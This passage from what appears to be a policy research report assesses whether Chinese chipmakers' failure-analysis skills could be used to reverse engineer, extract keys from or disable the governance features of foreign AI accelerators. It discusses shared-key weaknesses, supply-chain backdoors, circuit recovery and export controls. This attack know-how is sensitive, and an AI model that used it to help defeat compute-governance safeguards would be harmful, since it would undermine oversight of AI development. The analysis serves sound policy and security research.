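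Chips that report on their own use are harder to protect in this way, because they need a private key to sign their reports. Metering and location checks are therefore more exposed to key theft than licence checks, even if each chip has its own key. An attacker who copies a chip's unique key can forge only that chip's reports, but if a whole production run shares a key, copying it from one chip makes the reports of every chip in the run untrustworthy.

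A shared secret can also be less obvious. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure that generates a unique key from its own physical properties and loses the key if damaged. The chip could need this key to decrypt its firmware. But if all the chips use the same firmware, an attacker needs only one decrypted copy to run the rest, and an employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy without any laboratory work.

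Reverse engineering may also reveal a design flaw that software can exploit on every chip of the same model, in which case the number of ion beams would no longer matter. CNAS proposes a security module that stops a chip from running without current firmware and, where required, a current licence. This would force owners to install fixes, provided the flaw was in the firmware and did not disable the module. A flaw in the circuit could remain until someone replaced the chips.

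Petrie and Aarne want the flexHEG's checking processor to be open source, mainly so that rival governments can check that it has no hidden functions. Publishing the design would also let outside experts look for flaws before anyone manufactured millions of copies. China's ability to reconstruct the circuit by taking a chip apart would then hardly matter, because its engineers could read the design. They would still need a laboratory to alter the circuit or extract a key.

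An attacker might also want only the data on one machine, such as the weights of a valuable AI model. The difficulty of attacking many chips wouldn't protect that data, so the chip would have to erase its keys before an intruder could reach them. Stealing a model would seriously harm its owner, but it wouldn't remove the limits on other accelerators, so it would do much less to undermine a rule about how much computation a country may use.

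Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. A backdoor inserted during design, manufacturing or packaging could affect an entire production run without any work on individual chips. To insert one in an NVIDIA accelerator made by TSMC, China would need access to someone else's supply chain, but if a treaty also covered Huawei's accelerators, China would already control the factory. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes, so the treaty's inspectors would also have a use for failure-analysis skills.

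### What SMIC would give up

A state that used SMIC's instruments on foreign chips would have fewer left to improve its own production. According to the yield formula, finding and removing a cause that contributes 0.1 defects per square centimetre would raise the yield of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies by about 49%. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 implies production of roughly 89,000 of these accelerators a month. If moving 50 instruments delayed that improvement by a month, Huawei would lose about 44,000 accelerators, four times as many as the instruments could free in a year under the original assumptions.

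The comparison is rough, because a foreign accelerator may be worth several Ascends and SMIC may have spare instruments. Still, it suggests that mass alteration would be a poor use of equipment that SMIC needed to raise its yields. China could avoid this conflict by buying separate instruments for alteration. At the assumed $3 million each, 50 would cost $150 million. That price would be unlikely to deter a state, but suppliers would have to be willing and able to sell them.

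The demand on instruments would be even less of an obstacle to a single analysis. Using two instruments for three months would take 1% of a 50-instrument laboratory's annual capacity. If the target used a shared key or had a flaw that software could exploit, a state would have strong reason to commit that capacity.

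## Traces of failure analysis inside SMIC, Huawei and their suppliers

Failure analysts often publish their cases, and conferences usually print their employers' names, so papers can be more direct evidence of a laboratory's skill than yields are. By 2009 SMIC's engineers in Beijing and Shanghai were tracing faults to single transistors, on a process several generations older than N+2. There is much less published evidence from later years. No known paper, job advertisement or company filing describes SMIC or Huawei analysing a 7 nm-class chip, or using circuit edit on a chip of any generation.

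### Fault localization

The best-documented case is a paper by eight SMIC employees from the International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis (ISTFA), one of the field's main conferences. *A Transistor Level Failure Analysis Via Nano-Probing and Junction Stain TEM* (Su, Liang and colleagues, 2009) investigated failing SRAM cells at the 65 nm node. Transistors of that generation were flat, with a strip of lightly doped silicon next to the drain, the region through which current leaves. In the faulty transistors, a barely visible defect in the spacer, a thin wall of insulator beside the gate, had kept the dopant from reaching this strip.

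Missing dopant is hard to see, even in a TEM, because doped silicon is still almost entirely silicon. SMIC's analysts therefore combined nanoprobing with a stained TEM slice. The stain etches doped and undoped silicon at different speeds, so the boundary between them shows up in the image. GlobalFoundries' analysts also combined nanoprobing with TEM, but without the stain, on the memory cell with the abnormal gate.

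SMIC thus had people in China who could do nanoprobing twelve years before it made its first 7 nm-class chips. But a memory cell on a typical 65 nm process covered about half a square micrometre, roughly 20 times the area of a cell on N+3, so the needles had far more room. The transistors also had no fins. Knowing which transistor to measure and how to interpret an odd measurement probably carries over to N+3 better than the manual skill of landing the needles.

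SMIC continued this work for at least five years. ASM's speaker page from the 2014 symposium, *Ms. May Yang*, lists her as part of the "Analysis Lab" at SMIC's Beijing company and includes two papers. One covers light-emission microscopy on a running chip. The other uses nanoprobing, simulation and staining to explain why a transistor switched on at the wrong voltage. Neither title mentions a process node.

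Optical methods worked well for many generations of chips, according to *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA*, but they are too coarse to pick out one transistor at 7 nm. The nanoprobing papers are therefore the better evidence for premise 2.

### Cross-sectioning

The 2009 case also required a well-placed TEM slice, so it is evidence of cross-sectioning in China too. The next traces are from 2017, and their link to SMIC is less certain. The contents list of IEEE's 2017 *International Symposium on the Physical and Failure Analysis of Integrated Circuits* (IPFA), held in Chengdu, has at least six papers co-authored by Kary Chien, allowing for variant spellings. Chien appears to have worked for SMIC, but the list does not give employers.

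If the papers are SMIC's, its laboratory had become quite specialised. One title concerns a 28 nm "soft fail", a fault that typically appears only at some voltages or temperatures. The analysts examined several places on a single planar-view sample, a slice cut parallel to the chip's surface. This shows many transistors from above, so an analyst who isn't sure which one is faulty can check the neighbouring transistors before the evidence is gone. Other titles cover removing layers before making a TEM sample and marking the right spot with a focused ion beam.

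A 28 nm memory cell is about five times as large as one on N+3, and 28 nm transistors are flat. Transistors with fins are harder to slice, because the slice has to run along the right ridge of silicon. SMIC's first process with fins was 14 nm, which reached production in late 2019.

The only possible trace from Huawei is a 2023 paper in IEEE's *International Symposium on the Physical and Failure Analysis of Integrated Circuits*. It maps electric fields inside a sample by recording how the sample scatters a beam at each point of a scan. In a transistor, such a map could reveal misplaced dopant without staining. The last author, Heng Liao, has the same name as a HiSilicon chip architect, but the list again doesn't include employers, so the match could be a coincidence. Even if they are the same person, the title doesn't mention a node or a failed chip.

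### Circuit edit

None of these papers concerns circuit edit. Several of the 2017 titles mention focused ion beams, but for preparing samples, which is easier. An analyst cutting a slice doesn't need to preserve the rest of the die, whereas an operator editing a circuit has to find the right buried wire and leave the chip working. A laboratory could be excellent at preparing samples without ever having tried circuit edit.

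Companies sometimes publish on circuit edit. The 2023 IPFA list has two papers that use ion-beam edits to isolate faults, for example by disconnecting a suspect part of the circuit and testing again. Nothing ties either paper to SMIC or Huawei. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, is more likely than SMIC to have the skill, because circuit edit mostly serves chip designers, but it has left even fewer traces than SMIC. The case that Huawei can edit circuits therefore still rests on its commercial need to debug designs.

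That gap matters a good deal for premise 4, because someone needs localization and imaging to understand a foreign accelerator, but needs circuit edit to disable a function by rewiring the chip.

### Job advertisements and outside laboratories

A job advertisement that named both a process node and the failure-analysis instruments would be nearly as good evidence as a paper. SMIC's (中芯国际) recruitment notice for 2023 graduates offered research posts in Shanghai and Beijing, some also in Tianjin, for engineers in device design, process development and process integration. Process-integration engineers would act on a failure-analysis laboratory's findings, but the posts are no evidence about the laboratory itself. A search in Chinese found no SMIC advertisements for failure analysts, but this is weak evidence that SMIC never advertised for them, because companies usually take an advertisement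 down once they have filled the post.

The most detailed advertisement, *Lab Failure Analysis Engineer*, was for a post at Intel's flash-memory plant in Dalian, in north-eastern China. Intel advertised it shortly before the Korean company SK Hynix was due to complete its purchase of the business in March 2025. Intel wanted someone to operate emission microscopes and laser-stimulation equipment, use gallium ion beams and nanoprobes, and interpret TEM results with specialists. These tasks cover almost all of localization and cross-sectioning. Flash memory has a different structure from a processor, but an engineer who had done this job for a few years would be an obvious recruit for SMIC, as engineers from TSMC have been.

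SMIC and Huawei can also buy analysis from outside laboratories. One candidate is Wintech Nano, a Suzhou company that mainly does failure, materials and reliability analysis, according to the notes to its 2025 accounts (胜科纳米, *财务报表附注*, 2026). It has been listed on the Shanghai stock exchange since March 2025, so there is enough business in China to support a public company in this field. Its description of its services does not link it to SMIC, Huawei or a particular node, and establishing such a link would require its customer list.

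The accounts also show that 胜科纳米 has foreign subsidiaries that keep their books in Singapore dollars and Malaysian ringgit. A Chinese customer could therefore hand a chip to a Chinese company and have it analysed in Singapore rather than in China. Someone named Xiaomin Li, the same name as the company's legal representative, co-authored several papers at the 2023 IPFA. The papers cover problems such as residue on aluminium contact pads and moisture in a protective layer. Analysing these problems is useful to a factory but far easier than finding one bad transistor at 7 nm.

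| Trace | Node | Technique | Date | Done in China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 65 nm | Nanoprobing, stained TEM | 2009 | Almost certainly, by SMIC in Beijing and Shanghai |
| May Yang's papers | Not named | Emission microscopy, nanoprobing, staining | 2014 | Probably, by SMIC in Beijing |
| Kary Chien's papers | 28 nm in one title | TEM, ion-beam sample preparation, nanoprobing | 2017 | Probably, if the group was SMIC's |
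| Heng Liao's paper | Not named | Electric-field mapping in a TEM | 2023 | Unknown, and the link to Huawei is unconfirmed |
| Intel's advertisement | Flash memory | Optical localization, ion beams, nanoprobing, TEM | By early 2025 | Yes, in a foreign-owned plant |
| 胜科纳米 | Not named | Failure analysis as a service | 2025 | In Suzhou, possibly also abroad |

### Why the papers might have stopped

SMIC seems to have published on its newest processes before it came under sanctions. It was just bringing 65 nm into production in 2009, and 28 nm was its finest production process in 2017. At that pace, papers on 14 nm would have appeared from about 2020 and papers on 7 nm from about 2022. By then the United States had added Huawei (May 2019) and SMIC (December 2020) to its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to sell them American goods.

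Both companies then had good reasons to keep quiet about failure analysis. A paper on a faulty 7 nm transistor would confirm that SMIC was making 7 nm chips, and its cross-sections would reveal the transistor's dimensions and materials. Such papers also tend to name the instruments used, from which US officials could learn whose sales to investigate next. SMIC's silence about its laboratory also fits its general habit. It didn't announce the MinerVa chip or the Kirin 9000S, and outsiders learned of its processes from teardowns.

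The lack of published papers is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Suppose the probability that SMIC would publish nothing is 90% if it has a strong 7 nm laboratory and 98% if it doesn't. Someone who was 70% confident that the laboratory exists should then lower their confidence only to 68%. These probabilities are guesses, but any pair that allows for sanctions discouraging publication will give a similarly small change. The lack of papers doesn't prove a secret capability either, since a company with nothing to report would also publish nothing.

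Patents may be a better source. China normally publishes patent applications 18 months after filing, so a company that wants protection for a new way of preparing TEM samples has to disclose it. Papers from CSTIC, a semiconductor conference held in China, could also help fill the gap after 2017. Both sources would need careful reading, partly because a patent on sample preparation need not specify a process node, and companies patent methods they never use.

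### Foreign instruments

The titles and summaries of SMIC's papers name techniques but not the brands of instrument used. The leading makers of these instruments are American, European and Japanese, so SMIC's laboratory very probably depends on imports. Chinese companies have started to sell their own electron microscopes and ion-beam instruments, but no document shows SMIC or Huawei using them on advanced chips.

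Foreign makers of failure-analysis tools were still marketing to Chinese customers in 2026. Tescan, a Czech company, exhibited at the SEMICON China trade fair in Shanghai that March. Its range included an ion-beam microscope that can cut cross-sections, strip layers, prepare TEM slices and probe circuits inside the same machine, and a new ion column that it said made automated slicing up to 40% faster. Its stand focused mainly on advanced packaging. Thermo Fisher, an American company, uses its Chinese website to advertise an instrument that automatically prepares ultra-thin TEM samples. Neither company says who in China buys these machines, and it isn't clear whether either would sell to SMIC or repair a machine there.

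A laboratory can run for years on the instruments it already owns. 胜科纳米 writes off its machinery over three to ten years, so by its own accounting an instrument bought in 2024 could last until 2034. But ion sources and probe needles wear out much sooner, and complicated instruments need specialists to repair them. If a laboratory had 50 instruments in 2024, could buy no more, and lost a tenth of those remaining each year for lack of parts, it would have about 22 left in 2032, when governed accelerators might first be widespread. A team studying one foreign chip could still manage with two instruments, but the loss would be serious for a factory trying to raise its yields or a state trying to alter thousands of chips.

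### What the export controls cover

In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of scanning electron microscopes designed for imaging semiconductor devices or integrated circuits, because they can be used to "reverse engineer integrated circuits and perform chip design recovery". Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) lists them under the code 3B903. Exporters need a licence for every destination, and the bureau presumes it will refuse applications for a group of countries that includes China.

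The entry covers fewer microscopes than its title suggests. A microscope must meet every condition listed in *Classification Details*, including placing the sample to within 30 nm, measuring its position by laser, and storing images of more than 200 million pixels that overlap by less than 5%. These features are for photographing a whole chip and joining the images into one map. At 5 nm per pixel, a 200-million-pixel image covers 0.005 mm², so a 140 mm² phone processor would need about 28,000 images for each layer. An analyst looking for one broken wire needs only a few images, which an ordinary laboratory SEM can take.

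The same rule covers software that aligns SEM images of successive layers and extracts a circuit's layout or its netlist, the list of its components and connections. An American company also needs a licence to share the technology for developing or making these microscopes with a Chinese citizen on its staff, unless that person already had access when the rule took effect. The rule singles out tools for reconstructing a whole circuit, but it created no entry for most of the tools failure analysts use to find a fault in one, including focused ion beams, TEMs and nanoprobers.

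American controls alone would not keep such microscopes out of China, because other countries make them. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the CHIPSCANNER 150 Two-HS from Germany* (May 2025) describes a German scanning electron microscope with a laser-measured stage, built for chip inspection and reverse engineering. It looks very much like the kind of machine the American entry is meant to cover.

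The Bureau of Industry and Security said that its new controls matched those of several partners, and it exempts exports to countries that control the same items. Eleven days after publishing the rule, it added Denmark, Finland and Japan to the exemption for some of these items, according to the bureau's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). A separate table lists the items exempted for each country. Japan matters most here because two of the main makers of electron microscopes, Hitachi and JEOL, are Japanese.

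For SMIC and Huawei, the Entity List is the broader obstacle. It applies even to American instruments that no technical entry covers, so Thermo Fisher could be free to sell an ion-beam microscope to a Chinese university but need a licence to sell the same model to SMIC. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American control over goods made abroad. A European or Japanese instrument can now need an American licence too, depending on the technology in it and who is buying. An outside laboratory that isn't on the list would find instruments easier to buy, which is another reason to find out who its customers are.

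None of this counts against premise 3 as it stands, because an analyst in Beijing who uses an American microscope is still doing the analysis in China. The 2009 paper makes it hard to argue that SMIC had to send its difficult cases abroad, at least at 65 nm. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because having a good laboratory doesn't prove that SMIC needed it to raise its 7 nm yields. Relying on imported instruments does make China's skill less secure than it would be if China made its own. Automation increases that reliance, because part of the skill of cutting a good TEM slice is now built into software that a foreign company writes and maintains.

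## How analysing one's own chip differs from analysing a foreign one

Premise 4 is that the skill behind SMIC's and Huawei's chips would also work on a foreign governed accelerator. The same instruments would work, because an electron microscope can image any company's transistors. But a failure analyst at SMIC also has drawings of the chip, colleagues who designed it and a failed test to start from, none of which an analyst with an NVIDIA accelerator would have.

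How much that matters depends on the aim. Measuring how a factory made a chip takes much less effort than working out its circuit. Both are easier than reading a secret from a chip that still works, or changing what the chip does.

### What each analyst starts with

| Input | SMIC or Huawei, with its own chip | Analyst of a foreign governed accelerator | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout files | Complete | Missing | Die photographs, or a published or stolen design |
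| Test modes | Open | Locked or undocumented | Running ordinary software and watching the chip |
| The designer's help | Available | Missing | Patents, manuals, former employees |
| A known fault | Test results point to it | Nothing is broken | A change in the chip's behaviour |
| Spare samples | Every reject from the factory | A limited number, at a high price | Broken accelerators, for imaging only |
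| A chip that does not resist | Yes | No | None |

The most important difference is access to the layout files. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) describes the forms that a design takes before manufacture. Designers describe the circuit in a specialised programming language. Software turns that description into a netlist of logic gates, and then into a layout, which gives the position of every shape on every layer. HiSilicon has all of these for its own designs, and SMIC needs at least the layout to make the chip. When a test points to a suspect wire, their analysts can look up where it runs. An analyst with a foreign chip has only the finished product and must work backwards from it to the layout and netlist.

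Die photographs show where the processor cores and caches are, but not which wire carries a given signal. A published design, such as the open-source checking processor that Petrie and Aarne want, would help an analyst more. Stolen design files would help most, because they could supply the layout, the test modes and much of what the designers know. A state that could steal such files might therefore need less laboratory skill.

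A foreign accelerator has test modes too, but its maker has no reason to publish instructions for them. A careful maker would also lock them before sale, because they could expose the chip's secrets. The owner can still run programs on the accelerator and watch what it does, which reveals far less than a scan chain would.

A failure analyst also has something specific to look for, such as the one memory cell in millions that returns the wrong value, and can compare it with the working cells around it. In a working foreign accelerator, every transistor does what its designer intended, so the analyst has to find the few that enforce the rule without a fault to guide the search. The closest thing to a fault is a change in the chip's behaviour, for example when a licence expires.

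Having spare samples to analyse depends mostly on access to the chips. At a 65% yield, each wafer of phone processors gives SMIC nearly 160 rejects it can cut up. Epoch AI puts the price of NVIDIA's B300 accelerator at roughly $40,000, so 50 would cost $2 million. A state could easily afford that, but if a treaty required owners to account for every chip, 50 missing accelerators would be hard to explain. Accelerators that had failed in service would be good enough for imaging, but not for work that needs a running chip.

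### Measuring the process

Someone who wants to know how a factory builds its transistors can examine almost any of the billions on a chip, and can destroy the chip while doing so. The answer can be off by a few percent and still be useful. Yield work is very similar, because engineers who adjust a manufacturing process regularly slice chips and measure their layers.

The SemiAnalysis laboratory, where Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3, is a good test of how hard the task is for an outsider. The company built it in Hillsboro, Oregon, in 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. DAC's *Decoding from Token to Lithography* (2026), a talk announcement from a chip-design conference, lists equipment for grinding and etching samples, two kinds of ion-beam instrument, X-ray tomography and several electron microscopes. It lists no nanoprober and doesn't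 mention circuit edit.

That was enough to measure N+3's main dimensions without any of SMIC's files. Ahmad and Wagner report that the laboratory had already taken apart data-centre chips for paying clients, including an optical component with its electronics stacked in three dimensions.

SMIC's success therefore adds little evidence that China can cross-section foreign chips. If a private company can learn to do this in 18 months, a country with many chip factories almost certainly could too, whether or not SMIC had made a 7 nm-class chip. For someone already 95% sure of this, SMIC's success can add at most five percentage points of confidence.

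The comparison is slightly unfair to Chinese laboratories. SemiAnalysis can buy American instruments without the restrictions that SMIC faces, and Intel develops its manufacturing processes in Hillsboro, so experienced analysts live nearby. SemiAnalysis also says it has more revenue than TechInsights, so it is small only by the standards of a state or a large chipmaker. But SMIC already had its own analysts and instruments by 2009.

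SemiAnalysis lost some accuracy because it worked without layout files. In the clearest case, a cut meant for graphics logic hit memory instead. That memory had eight transistors per cell, so Ahmad and Wagner could only estimate the size of the more common six-transistor cell, which makes up the largest caches.

A smaller problem is that an analyst without a chip's layout cannot look up where to cut. On one metal layer of TSMC's N6, Ahmad and Wagner measured a wire spacing of about 43 nm where they expected about 40, probably because the wiring was sparse at that spot. They found only one type of standard cell in the Kirin 9030's processor cores, but a few cuts cannot rule out another type elsewhere on the chip. They also warn that some upper metal layers may have different spacings in denser areas.

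None of this affects the conclusion that N+3 is a 7 nm-class process. For this aim, almost all of the skill transfers, and the missing files cause inconvenience and waste some samples.

### Chips denser than SMIC can make

NVIDIA's current accelerators are much denser and larger than anything SMIC makes. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and N3P, the TSMC process for NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator, at 224 million. NVIDIA says Rubin has 336 billion transistors and two compute dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print. Eight stacks of memory surround these dies, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*, and each stack is 12 dies high.

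| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak density of the process, million transistors per mm² | 113 | 224 |
| Transistors | Up to 16 billion | 336 billion |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 |
| Total area of compute dies | About 140 mm² | About 1,700 mm² |
| Memory dies in the package | 8 | 96 |

Doubling the density puts neighbouring transistors about 30% closer together. An optical instrument that narrows a search to a 200 nm square would leave about nine transistors to check on Rubin and about five on N+3. The analyst also has to separate Rubin's dies from the package without cracking them. The compute dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a base layer that carries thousands of fine connections between them.

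Analysts can handle kinds of chip that their own country does not manufacture, which makes this obstacle less serious. TechInsights, for example, is based in Ottawa, and Canada has no factory for leading-edge processors. TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Process Analysis* (2026), published in April, covers the structure and materials of Intel's newest process. The company's *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026), published in May, gives electrical measurements of logic transistors from the finished processor. Its *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* covers Samsung's leading process.

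Intel's and Samsung's processes both use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. These transistors are a generation newer than N3P's, which still have fins. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites TechInsights' densities of about 238 million transistors per square millimetre for Intel's process and 231 million for Samsung's, both slightly above N3P's. These figures depend heavily on the counting method, and Ahmad and Wagner's comparison with N+3 implies about 184 million for Intel.

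A country's ability to analyse chips therefore depends more on instruments and experience than on which nodes it can manufacture. A domestic factory gives a laboratory a reason to buy the instruments and regular practice in using them, but TechInsights can get both from clients. SMIC's engineers could also practise on newer chips by buying phones and laptops that contain them.

The density gap will probably widen before governed accelerators become common in the 2030s. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's Feynman generation, due in 2028, to stack at least two layers of logic. It calculates that this would give Feynman over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for a chip on SMIC's next process. An analyst might have to remove one layer to see the layer beneath it, but Huawei's engineers have some experience with stacked circuits because the Kirin 9050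 Pro uses them.

### Recovering the circuit

An analyst who wants to know how an accelerator checks a licence needs at least the relevant part of its netlist. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, divides netlist recovery into five stages. Analysts remove the package and expose the chip's layers, photograph each layer, and join the photographs into a map. They then label the wires and transistors on the map and trace the connections between logic gates.

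Yield work is good preparation for the first two stages. *Automated Workflow for High-Precision Delayering and Failure Analysis in 7nm Programmable Logic* (2026), a conference paper from October, describes a system that removes layers from 7 nm chips, photographs them and recognises which layer it has reached. The system is meant for failure analysis, but someone recovering a circuit could use much of the same skill.

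The later stages have less in common with yield work. Failure analysts usually expose one small area and can stop once they find the fault. Recovering a circuit requires a complete and accurate map of every layer in the area of interest. It also requires expertise in image recognition and logic design, which a factory's failure-analysis laboratory needs less often.

Photographing a whole accelerator die would take a long time but is feasible for a state. At 5 nm per pixel, an 850 mm² die takes 34 trillion pixels per layer. A microscope that recorded 20 million pixels a second without a break would need about 20 days for one layer and ten months for 15 layers. Ten such microscopes could finish in a month. The speed and number of layers are assumptions, and smaller pixels would increase the time considerably.

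Mistakes in the map are a bigger problem. Suppose software correctly labels 99.99% of the wires and contacts, and a typical gate has four transistors and five wires or contacts. One Rubin die has about 168 billion transistors, so its map would contain about 21 million mistakes. Any of them could make two separate wires look connected or hide a real connection.

Mapping a second copy of the chip would help. If the mistakes in the two maps were independent, both maps would be wrong at the same place only about 2,100 times. But analysts would have to settle about 42 million disagreements between the maps, and some mistakes would recur on every copy because the wires are too close together to tell apart. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, partly because analysts can't undo damage they cause while removing layers.

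As of 2026, published research is still far from recovering the design of a chip like Rubin. Karadağ and colleagues found that most papers that name a process cover flat transistors at 180 to 28 nm, made with processes introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover finned transistors, and none cover gate-all-around ones. Recognition software trained on one chip often does poorly on another because the shapes, materials and image quality differ.

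Researchers can train the software on artificial images generated from layouts, so they don't have to label real photographs by hand. In August 2026, *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* still called accurate labelling a challenge, because the images are noisy and uneven in quality and the structures are complex. It noted that deep learning does better than older image-processing methods.

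Karadağ and colleagues think that fully automated recognition will remain unrealistic and that people will have to correct the results. They support the first claim with papers from 2018 and 2020, before most of the recent progress in AI, so this forecast may not hold for long. Better software could find more of the mistakes itself, but it could not restore a part of the chip that an analyst had scraped away.

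The published papers probably understate what states can do. The review includes only peer-reviewed work in English, so it leaves out Chinese-language papers and secret research. Karadağ and colleagues also note that the instruments cost millions of dollars, so in practice they are used mainly for national security and supply-chain checks. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a project to analyse whole 10 nm chips, a more advanced node than most published work covers. Companies also sell this service, and TechInsights' *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering* lists circuit extraction as one thing that semiconductor reverse engineering can include.

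Once analysts have a netlist, they still have to understand it. It contains no names or comments, only what researchers call a "sea of gates". Analysts first divide it into blocks, then identify what each block computes and how the blocks work together. According to Karadağ and colleagues, almost all published methods assume a netlist without mistakes, but netlists recovered from physical chips are rarely free of them. In the last step, experts still work out by hand what a recovered algorithm is for. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) also identifies problems that nobody has yet tackled.

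A newcomer could not simply download a working system. Karadağ and colleagues examined the 30 tools and datasets that researchers had made public and could reproduce the main results of only seven papers. Most of the other attempts failed because test data or evaluation tools were missing. A state laboratory would have to build much of its own software, and experience at SMIC would be of limited help with that.

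Chip designers can make recovery harder still. *ProCamo* (Kim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes gates that look alike and get their function from a code the owner loads after manufacture, so even a perfect image of the chip would not reveal what its circuit does. With the wrong code, a gate's output may be correct, inverted or unpredictable. Kim and colleagues designed an encryption block this way on a 28 nm process but tested it only in simulation. The chip also has to receive the code from somewhere, so an analyst might look for the code instead of inferring each gate's function.

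But an analyst may not need to map the whole circuit. The security blocks in Petrie's off-switch proposal have fewer than 40,000 transistors each. With the same 99.99% accuracy, the map of one block would contain about five mistakes, few enough to check by hand. If an accelerator had thousands of identical blocks, a single chip would also provide plenty of samples. The analyst would still have to find a security block among billions of other transistors and work out how it connects to the part it controls.

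Skill in yield work therefore transfers partly to circuit recovery. It covers preparing and imaging the chip, which may be most of the work for one small block, but for a whole accelerator most of the work is software and interpretation.

### Reading or changing a protected function

An analyst who only wants to measure a process or recover a circuit can destroy the chip while doing so. Someone who wants to remove a limit needs an accelerator that still works afterwards, and someone who wants a secret key has to reach it before the chip erases it.

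A complete netlist would show where a chip stores its key, but not what the key is. Every chip of a model has the same netlist, but each well-designed accelerator has its own key, which the maker writes into it after manufacture. Analysts can sometimes read stored data from the silicon, as IOActive did with a cheap microcontroller. Tamper-responsive hardware is meant to prevent this.

Two tasks in yield work and debugging are fairly close to analysing a foreign chip. Analysts use optical instruments to watch running chips, and designers use circuit edit to rewire prototypes that have to work afterwards. Both groups, however, know where to look, face no alarms, and can easily replace a ruined prototype. Circuit edit is the closer parallel, but there is only indirect evidence that Huawei uses it.

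Analysts also learn less from failed attempts on a protected chip. When a circuit edit fails at Huawei, engineers can test the prototype, check the layout and ask its designer what went wrong. An accelerator that has erased its secrets may look the same whichever mistake set off the alarm. Developing a method on such chips could therefore take far more attempts than using it. Once an analyst has a method that works one time in 20, the first success would cost an average of $800,000 in chips, at $40,000 per accelerator, which would not stop a state.

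The value of SMIC's skill also depends on where the protected function is. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the checking processor on the accelerator's main die, where its signals would be much harder for an attacker to alter. Alternatively, another company could add the processor to an existing accelerator and protect both with an enclosure. This would be quicker to deploy, but an attacker might be able to separate the processor from the accelerator. Getting through the enclosure would take different skills from examining single transistors, so SMIC's experience would help less.

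Petrie and Aarne's fastest options change only the accelerator's firmware or software and rely on the hardware's existing, limited security. An attacker who found a flaw in that firmware might not need a laboratory. Transistor-level skill matters most for security functions on the main die, which would offer the strongest protection but take the longest to introduce.

The people with the most relevant experience often work in security laboratories, where they try to break payment cards and other protected chips so that the makers can fix the weaknesses. They regularly deal with alarms, locked test modes and missing design files, which are rare in a chip factory. SMIC and Huawei could excel at failure analysis without employing such specialists, and China could have them even if SMIC had never made a 7 nm-class chip. SMIC's production record therefore gives premise 4 very little support for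 this last aim.

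## Direct evidence of Chinese work on foreign chips

The best evidence for premise 4 would be a case of a Chinese laboratory taking apart a foreign chip and understanding it, because this wouldn't depend on yield estimates or on guesses about who did SMIC's failure analysis. Chinese teardowns, the 2025 dispute over NVIDIA's H20 accelerator and the copying of foreign chipmaking machines are all relevant, though some of this evidence has little to do with analysing chips.

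### Teardowns and recovered circuits

A Chinese teardown would prove more the further the analysts got. Measuring a foreign chip's transistors and wires would prove little, because SemiAnalysis's new laboratory can do that too. Recovering the netlist of a security block would be much stronger evidence. Reading a key from a chip whose alarms were working would come close to proving premise 4.

It is hard to tell from English-language research which of these things Chinese laboratories have managed to do. The review by Karadağ and colleagues leaves out secret work and papers in Chinese, so it cannot show which is the most advanced foreign chip whose circuit a Chinese team has recovered. A Chinese paper describing circuitry recovered from a foreign 7 nm chip would be more advanced than most of the work the review covers.

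The resemblance between SMIC's N+1 process and TSMC's doesn't fill the gap, because hired engineers could explain it as well as a teardown could.

### The H20 dispute

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials had an obvious reason to take apart NVIDIA's H20 chip. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over concerns that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). NVIDIA had developed the H20 for China after the United States restricted exports of better accelerators in late 2023. The Trump administration banned its sale in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, according to Samaa TV.

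Looking for a hidden off-switch in a chip is very similar to the task in premise 4, because nothing in the chip is broken and its designer won't help.

The regulator gave no sign that anyone had done this. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cites US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and a claim it attributed to unnamed US experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "already mature". A company can have a mature technology without building it into a particular chip. The regulator then told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). If it had found a backdoor in its own laboratory, it would have had less need to ask, unless it wanted to hide how much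 it knew.

NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It expanded on this in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit. It gave the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for its own agencies. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The post contains no test results that an outsider could check.

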